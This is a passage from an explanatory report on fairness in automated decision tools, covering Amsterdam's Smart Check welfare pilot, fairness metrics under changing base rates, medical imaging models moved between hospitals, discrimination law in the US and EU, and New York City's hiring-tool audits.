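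Reweighting also made things worse for full-time parents, a group the city had not tested. They already had a higher FPR than other applicants, and Lighthouse Reports found that the difference grew after reweighting. The city later confirmed that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. No organisation can test every group, but parents were an obvious choice because an earlier Amsterdam scorecard had treated parenthood as a risk factor. The Dutch government had also resigned in 2021 after authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

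### The pilot

In a pilot from April to August 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications. These dates come from openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, which described the pilot after it ended. The model's official entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July, but it was written before the pilot and describes a plan. Lighthouse Reports gives June to August.

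The gaps reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. The model also sent more applications to investigators, although the city had wanted fewer, and its flags were barely more likely to be right than the caseworkers' had been. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

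### Competing readings of the failure

According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's own evaluation found that Smart Check seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but its bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account of the model's accuracy is less favourable but better documented, because the newsroom published the underlying counts. Neither comparison with caseworkers is strong, because the model had replaced them during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center's article describes a person reviewing each application at the same time, but this may refer to the checks that staff made after the model flagged an application.

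"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the evidence on bias. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a rate 22% higher. The 95% interval for the gap would run from about −1 to 5 percentage points, which includes zero. If the model wrongly flagged 25% of the men, the same relative difference would give an interval of about 1 to 10 points, and chance could not easily explain the gap.

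Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low for ordinary applicants, which would explain the extra investigations and would have been easy to fix. It has no such explanation for the reversal. Reweighting by nationality can't be the only cause, since the gap between men and women reversed too.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to test and refine the model. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, wanted the pilot to stop because he thought the model would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and had not proved useful enough to justify the risk. Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, pointed out that stopping sent applicants back to caseworkers with their own biases.

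Berkers is right about that, but the pilot gave the city little reason to prefer the model. If the model found errors no better than caseworkers did, there was no benefit to justify the risk. This is a good argument against Smart Check as it stood in 2023, but a much weaker one against all such models, because one short pilot can't show whether a better label or a higher threshold would have worked.

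### When base rates change

Some fairness results survive a change in the people being assessed. Suppose that after launch the tax office simplifies a form that people in group B often got wrong, and the group's base rate falls from 40% to 25%. If the tool's error rates stay the same, group B's new PPV is

If the base rate (*p*) is 25%, the true positive rate (TPR) is 70% and the false positive rate (FPR) is 20%, then the positive predictive value (PPV) is *p* × TPR / [*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR] = 0.25 × 0.7 / (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 54%.

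The positive predictive value was 70% for both groups before, and it is still 70% for group A. The tool no longer satisfies predictive parity, although nobody has changed it. The FPR gap is still 12.5 points and the FNRs are still equal.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that this holds in general if the recorded facts among people in the same group with the same label are distributed as they were in the test. The tool uses only those facts, so it will flag the same share of honest people in group B even if the number of honest people changes. A tool that satisfied equalised odds will therefore continue to satisfy it. Demographic parity and predictive parity will usually fail if the groups' base rates change by different amounts. In a simulation with varying base rates, the gap in error rates stayed at about 3 points, while the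 gap in flag rates rose from almost nothing to over 20 points.

Under the same assumption, the office can estimate a new base rate before any audits finish:

*p* = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If the tool starts flagging 32.5% of group B's returns instead of 40%, the estimated base rate is (0.325 − 0.2) / (0.7 − 0.2), or 25%. The estimate will be wrong if the new form prevented only the obvious mistakes, because the remaining errors would be harder to spot and the TPR would fall.

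Changing base rates probably don't explain what happened in Amsterdam. The city had equalised the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. If non-Dutch applicants had the higher base rate at that point, their false positive rate (FPR) must also have been higher. With the same FPRs and base rates closer together, the pilot would have wrongly flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants than of Dutch applicants, but the opposite happened. Either the error rates changed, or chance produced part of the reversal.

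### When honest people start to look different

Equalised odds can stop holding after launch, just as predictive parity can, if the circumstances of honest people change. Suppose many honest people in group B start selling things through online marketplaces, and the tool treats extra sources of income as a warning sign. Its FPR for group B then rises from 20% to 30%.

| Group B | In the test | Errors become rarer | Honest returns look riskier |
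|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| FPR | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| FNR | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| PPV | 70% | 54% | 61% |
| Flag rate | 40% | 32.5% | 46% |
| False positive share | 12% | 15% | 18% |

The false positive share rises in both cases, so an office using Amsterdam's metric would see a larger gap without knowing which change caused it.

The launch can cause a change of this second kind, because a live tool is also used on honest people who never looked suspicious enough to investigate. Its FPR may then be lower than in the test, and may fall further for one group than for another.

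An auditor can use the method in *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) to calculate the largest gap a model could have in any population within a chosen distance of the test data. Distance here means how much people's recorded facts would have to change. The method holds the mix of groups and labels fixed, so it covers the marketplace sellers but not a fall in the base rate. Someone also has to choose the distance, and there is no obvious way to do that before launch. Too small a distance makes the result falsely reassuring, and hardly any useful tool will pass if the distance is too large.

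### Models moved between hospitals

Medical imaging provides the best evidence on how often fairness carries over to new people, because researchers can run the same model on images from several hospitals. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on X-rays from Spain, Vietnam and other parts of the United States. Within the Boston data, existing methods could close gaps between groups with little loss of accuracy.

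Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but fairness carried over less reliably. The researchers looked at 16 combinations of a medical finding and a patient characteristic. In five, the models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. It was strong in others, such as fluid around the lungs, where the gaps between age groups in Boston predicted those elsewhere almost perfectly.

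One model, trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays with no sign of disease, had almost equal FPRs for women and men there. A false positive here is an ill patient whom the model labels as healthy. On the Boston images, the model's FPR rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

Yang and colleagues found that models whose internal representations contained the least information about patients' age, race and sex had smaller gaps elsewhere than models chosen for having the smallest gap in the test. They caution that choosing models with the least demographic information would be a mistake for diseases such as breast cancer, where sex is medically relevant.

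Sometimes the threshold needs to change. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models at the same two hospitals, using one threshold per model for all patients. At both hospitals, no model differed significantly between racial groups in how well it ranked patients with a finding above patients without it. Yet the gap in false positive rates was significant for 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. The median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 percentage points in Boston and 6 at Stanford. Chance alone would have produced gaps of about 4 and 3 points.

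The difference between the hospitals is somewhat exaggerated because the Boston data included Hispanic patients and the Stanford data did not. The largest gap among four groups tends to be bigger than the largest among three. The tests could also have missed differences of several points in ranking. Still, a hospital that adopts such a model should check the threshold on its own patients before it pays for retraining.

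A hospital that rechecks only a model's accuracy may miss a change in its fairness. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* examined predictions of death in intensive care across US hospitals and found that racial fairness varied from place to place in a different pattern from accuracy and calibration.

### What staff do with a flag

Even if a tool's error rates stay the same, the burden on each group depends on what people do with its output. According to the Algorithm Register, one member of the enforcement staff in Amsterdam's pilot checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and someone in another department made the decision. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged. The bias tests before the pilot had covered only the model's part in this process.

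Suppose tax officials review every flag before opening an audit. They cancel half of the wrong flags in group A but only a quarter of those in group B, perhaps because they know less about group B's kinds of work. Needless audits fall to 30 of 800 honest people in group A (3.75%) and 90 of 600 in group B (15%). Both groups are better off, but an honest person in group B is now four times as likely to face an audit as one in group A, up from 2.7 times before the review. Officials could also narrow the gap, so the office has to record the tool's flag and the official's decision separately to find out which effect their review has.

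Amsterdam sensibly trained its staff not to trust the model too much, but training doesn't guarantee that people will catch a tool's mistakes. The hospital doctors described earlier could overrule a cost-based score, but they corrected little of its bias.

Staff can also distort the labels used to judge the tool after launch. An auditor who knows that the tool flagged a return may search it longer and find a small mistake, which the office then counts as a success for the tool. The office can guard against this by mixing randomly chosen returns with the flagged ones and not telling auditors which are which.

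### From a silent trial to a stopping rule

An organisation can find many of these problems before they hurt anyone by running the tool on new cases for a few months while staff decide as usual, without seeing its output. Experienced investigators then recheck a random sample of the flagged and unflagged cases. Amsterdam's trial came close to this, but investigators rechecked only the flagged applications, which reveals little about errors the model missed. If a proper check is a burden, as a tax audit is, the organisation can use cases it was already going to select at random for examination.

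If the silent trial goes well, a limited launch can test the tool and the staff together. The organisation should randomly assign cases to either the tool or the existing process, and follow up both groups in the same way. Amsterdam switched everyone to the model at once, which left it without a comparison. A launch in a single district would be simpler, but its results might not hold in other districts. The organisation should also investigate a small random share of unflagged cases to count false negatives.

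Flag rates for each group are available as soon as the tool is in general use and can give early warning of a change. Error rates take longer because they need new labels. The organisation should repeat the full test whenever the model, the rules or the source of an input changes. It should also add to the test any group that complaints suggest it overlooked, as Amsterdam overlooked parents.

The team also has to decide before launch what result would end the pilot. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of AI for prenatal scans. Only 11 reported a fairness audit, and none reported setting a fairness threshold in advance. Amsterdam's team knew that bias could end the project, but the alderman required certainty that the model did not discriminate. No pilot could have met that condition, and neither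 could the caseworkers.

A workable rule includes a metric, a tolerance, a number of cases and a deadline. Suppose the tax office tolerates an FPR gap of 5 points, and the rates in its limited launch are 7.5% in group A and 15% in group B. With 500 honest returns from each group, the 95% interval for the gap is about 3.6 to 11.4 points, so the office can't yet tell whether the gap exceeds its tolerance. With 2,000 from each, the interval is about 5.6 to 9.4 points, all above the tolerance, so the office should stop. If it wants to check the results repeatedly as they come in, it needs the sequential methods described earlier.

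The rule should also cover an inconclusive result. De Koning and the alderman disagreed about how to treat one, and they had to settle it after the pilot, under political pressure. A public body should probably withdraw a tool if its results are still inconclusive at the deadline, unless the tool has clearly done better than the body's staff for the people it burdens.

Withdrawing a tool returns its decisions to people, so the rule should also specify who will measure those people's error rates. Amsterdam promised a report on bias in its caseworkers' decisions, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

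## What the law asks for and how required audits have worked

An organisation can choose its own metric, tolerance and stopping rule, but it must also satisfy discrimination law. That law mostly concerns whether someone treated people differently because of their group, and whether a neutral rule excludes one group without good reason. Few laws require a fairness test. New York City has required one for some hiring tools since July 2023, so its experience helps show what such a requirement achieves.

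### Different treatment and unequal effects

Treating someone worse because of their race or sex is called disparate treatment in American law and direct discrimination in European law. A tool that subtracts ten points from every woman's score does this. Using a neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage without adequate justification is called disparate impact, or indirect discrimination in Europe.

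The American doctrine of disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power required a high-school diploma for its better jobs. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The company couldn't show that having a diploma was related to job performance, and the Court held the requirement unlawful regardless of the company's intent.

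Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US law on job discrimination, now requires applicants to show first that a particular practice has an unequal effect on their group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if the employer shows this, the applicants win if it refuses to adopt an equally good alternative with a smaller effect on their group.

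Applicants usually prove the unequal effect by comparing selection rates, as demographic parity does. PPV and calibration are relevant to whether a score predicts job performance. Searching for an equally accurate model with smaller gaps, described earlier as a remedy, may also turn up an alternative that could cause the employer to lose its case.

Group metrics reveal much less about disparate treatment. An attribute-swap test comes closest to detecting it, but a classifier that never receives the group variable will normally pass. For most classifiers, a gap between groups therefore matters in law mainly as an unequal effect, which not every law covers. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that the US Constitution forbids only purposeful discrimination, so a Black taxpayer would struggle to win a constitutional case on the IRS audit gap alone.

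### Why courts look at selection rates

The four-fifths rule compares selection rates, and European judges have used similar figures. Britain once allowed workers to claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition, a ratio of 0.89. In 1999 the European Court of Justice thought the difference did not look large enough on its face to suggest discrimination.

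Selection rates are often used in court partly because the data are available, whereas calculating a false negative rate requires performance records for people the employer rejected. The 1978 US guidelines included a provision closer to the error-rate criteria. If a group scored lower on a selection test but did the job at least as well, the employer was generally supposed to investigate the test for "unfairness", where this was technically feasible. The EEOC has voted to withdraw these guidelines.

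A tool can therefore score well on the impact ratio, the measure used in law, even when its error rates differ widely between groups. The version of the tax tool that flagged 300 returns in each group had an impact ratio of 1.00, but it flagged honest people in group A six times as often as those in group B.

### Whether each group can have its own threshold

Several of the repairs described earlier set a different threshold for each group, which is generally illegal in American hiring. In the 1980s the US Employment Service reported applicants' aptitude scores as percentiles within their own racial group, so people with the same reported score could have quite different raw scores. Congress banned the practice in 1991. Employers may not adjust test scores or use different cut-offs because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. US credit rules also bar lenders from considering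 an applicant's race or sex.

Discarding a test's results can also be unlawful. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. This is a good legal reason to test a classifier before launch, because an employer that changes a label or an input before anyone applies isn't taking a result away from anyone.

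European law can be just as strict. The Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums, even though sex helps predict claims.

The law leaves some room for argument. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed COMPAS to use sex because this made the scores more accurate, though the defendant had argued due process, not equal protection. Hellman argues that using race to decide which other facts to rely on need not count as disparate treatment. A cautious organisation would still try better data, labels and models first, and take legal advice before setting a threshold of 70 for group B and 50 for group A.

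### The EU's postponed duty

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against any they find. Their technical documentation must describe the metrics they used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. The Act doesn't specify which metric to use or how large a disparity is acceptable, so two providers could both comply while using quite different tests.

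High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, score people for credit or assess claims for public benefits. Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably have counted as high-risk. The invented tax office's tool probably wouldn't, because the Act's preamble excludes tax authorities' administrative tools from the law-enforcement category.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. A stand-alone system already on the market before the 2027 date is exempt unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, as Orrick explains.

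The main argument for the delay is that the technical standards for demonstrating compliance weren't ready, and a company that guessed at them might have had to do the work twice. But the exemption for existing systems rewards vendors for launching before the deadline. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could run for years without its vendor having a duty to examine its data. Ordinary EU discrimination law applies to such a tool from its first day, so a rejected applicant can complain, but she would need figures that the vendor may never have calculated.

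### The American retreat from unequal-effects law

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then removed disparate impact from its credit rules, effective 21 July 2026. When it proposed the change, the bureau argued that the equal credit statute contains no language about effects.

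Employment followed on 9 June 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. The department announced that the guidelines had "pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination", because unequal results could make an employer liable whatever its intent. On 30 June the EEOC withdrew two other documents that were nearly 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). In December it voted to withdraw the 1978 guidelines.

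Lawyers disagree about which federal agencies the June opinion binds. The National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes it as binding on all of them, while Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC, which requested it. Neither describes it as binding on courts. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the opinion doesn't amend Title VII, and advises employers to review any policy that uses race or sex in employment decisions.

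The case for these changes has some merit. An employer that fears a lawsuit over unequal selection rates can easily avoid it by picking people by race until the rates match. Justice Scalia warned of this conflict in *Ricci*. Rates may also differ for reasons unrelated to the employer.

Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that the Justice Department's opinion mischaracterises how the standard of proof works and misconstrues the statute, according to the abstract of their essay in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They seem to be right about the standard of proof. An unequal rate begins the inquiry under Title VII, and an employer that can justify its test does not need a quota. The pressure to use quotas comes mostly from treating a cut-off such as four-fifths as conclusive.

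Classifiers also make it harder to defend a law that covers only intentional discrimination. A learning algorithm has no motive, and its developers may not know that an input stands in for race. Such a law gives them less legal reason to find out.

Employers can't safely stop testing, because applicants can still sue under Title VII. Husch Blackwell reports that former EEOC leaders called the opinion a risk to employers, possibly for this reason. The Fair Housing Act also still covers unequal effects, under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling.

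### Colorado and other states

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have been the broadest state law on the subject. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful unequal effects, and most users to carry out impact assessments. The state repealed it before it took effect and replaced it with a disclosure law that starts on 1 January 2027.

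Governor Jared Polis had complained, when signing the original law, that it regulated a system's results regardless of intent. Businesses also objected to the cost and to the vagueness of "reasonable care". Disclosure is cheaper and easier to check. But an applicant who learns that software rejected her still doesn't know whether it rejects people like her more often, and the company may not know either.

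Other states have kept or extended their rules. Cunningham and Witt (2026) describe amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that, since 1 January 2026, have prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice. In California, regulations in force since October 2025 make an employer's testing for bias, or lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. The quality, scope and recency of the test matter, as does the employer's response to the results. This seems better designed than simply requiring a test, because a weak test does little to help the employer's case.

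### What New York City requires

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), issued by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), requires the auditor to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Black women. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses each group's "scoring rate", the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample.

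The employer publishes a summary and notifies candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. In one of the rule's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws might apply.

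Many tools fall outside the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether a tool meets this test, so a company whose recruiters glance at a score but are supposed to make up their own minds may decide that it needs no audit.

### What researchers found when they looked for audits

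For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Since employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, an outsider can't tell whether the other employers broke it.

Companies may also be more likely to publish favorable audits. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of impact ratios were above 0.8. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes their explanation that a company's lawyers may think it safer to publish nothing than to publish a bad audit, which could help applicants sue.

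Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for much longer and found 116 audits, in 44 reports, published up to November 2024. The results were less favorable, as 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of the ratios below 0.8 came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

Many audits were hard to interpret. The researchers couldn't find the type of job in 62% of them, or the date of the tool's first use in 86%, although employers must publish that date. In 54%, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because each group's rate is supposed to be divided by the rate of the most selected group. Reports for JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analysis of HireVue's tools.

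The rule lets auditors use "test data" when there are too few real applicants. Some used test data that could reveal nothing about the tool. One audit used scores from a random number generator, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate. An auditor also said tools had "passed" when data on most applicants' race or sex was missing.

### Enforcement

DCWP relied on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. DCWP had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems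 in the same set. DCWP had also not consulted the city's technology office.

The fine can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote, so ignoring the law was probably cheaper than hiring an auditor.

DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and in 2026 it got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to expect tougher enforcement and to list their automated hiring tools. DCWP's early priorities also include pricing and subscriptions, so it will have to divide its attention between those and hiring audits.

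The city's rule defines the racial and sex categories as those that employers must report to the EEOC on a federal form. The EEOC voted 2–1 in December to end that requirement, as Hsu (2026) reports in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*. Read literally, the city's definition may soon no longer refer to any categories. DCWP can fix this by writing the categories into its own rule.

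### What a lawful audit can leave untested

A New York audit compares how often a tool selects applicants from different groups. A tool that picked applicants at random would do very well, because every group's selection rate would be about the same. The audit doesn't compare error rates or check whether the tool chooses capable people. It also doesn't cover age, disability, or what a recruiter does with the tool's output.

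The scoring rate can hide a gap even in what the audit does measure. Suppose the scores in two equally large groups follow bell curves of the same width, and the averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. The auditor divides applicants at the median, but employers with many applicants usually interview far fewer than half:

| Who advances | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Impact ratio |
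|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone above the median | 54% | 46% | 0.85 |
| The top 10% | 11.7% | 8.3% | 0.70 |
| The top 1% | 1.26% | 0.74% | 0.59 |

The published ratio would be 0.85, which looks acceptable under the four-fifths rule, but the ratio at the cut-off the employer uses might be 0.70 or lower.

An auditor may also pool applicants from different jobs and employers, which in the pymetrics records hid adverse impact in many individual positions.

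An auditor may also omit the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary gives the number of people in the category and their selection rate. In another of the rule's examples, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women, of whom 7 out of 17 advance. They are under 1% of the applicants, so the auditor could leave that ratio out. This has some statistical justification, because one more successful woman would raise the ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. But the rule lets auditors omit small groups every year, even though combining several years' data might give a reliable answer.

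Missing data affect far more people. Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues found, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The auditor must report how many but can otherwise ignore them. If a tool selected *s* of *n* known members of a group, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the true selection rate could be anywhere from

*s* / (*n* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

In the example with the Native American women, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84, and another 250 applicants were of unknown race or sex. In the extreme case where all 250 were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27 if the other groups' rates stayed the same. If only 38 were Black, in line with the Black share of the known applicants, the range would be 0.77 to 0.94, which still includes values below four-fifths.

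Across the real audits, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption, and 28% could be if the missing applicants resembled the known ones. Many of the reassuring ratios might therefore have fallen below 0.8 if the auditor had included the missing applicants. These figures are worst cases, so they don't show that this many tools had an adverse impact.

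Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require auditors to publish such ranges and to use employers' actual cut-offs. They also want employers to register an audit with the regulator before using a tool, so that the regulator can see who has not done one. An employer can do some of this before any new law passes. Its auditor already has the scores, so recalculating the ratios at the employer's real cut-off, for each job with enough applicants, would add little to the audit's cost.
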